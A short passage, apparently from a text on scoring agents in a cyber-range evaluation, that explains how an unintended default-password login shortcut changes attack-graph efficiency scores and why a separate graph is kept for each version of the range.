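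Adding an edge to the graph can also lower the scores of agents that never used it. Suppose the builders of the three-server network accidentally left a remote-login service on the database server open to the internet, with a default password. An agent logs in and reaches the goal in one step. The graph lacks this edge and its minimum is two steps, so the agent's efficiency is 200%. With the edge added, the minimum is one step and the agent scores 100%. An earlier agent that took two steps, going through the web server, falls from 100% to 50%.

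If the login service was open during both runs, the earlier agent missed a shorter route, and its lower score is fair. If the builders then close the service, later agents face a different network, and the two-step route is again the best possible. The evaluator therefore has to keep a separate graph for each version of the range and record which version each agent attacked.
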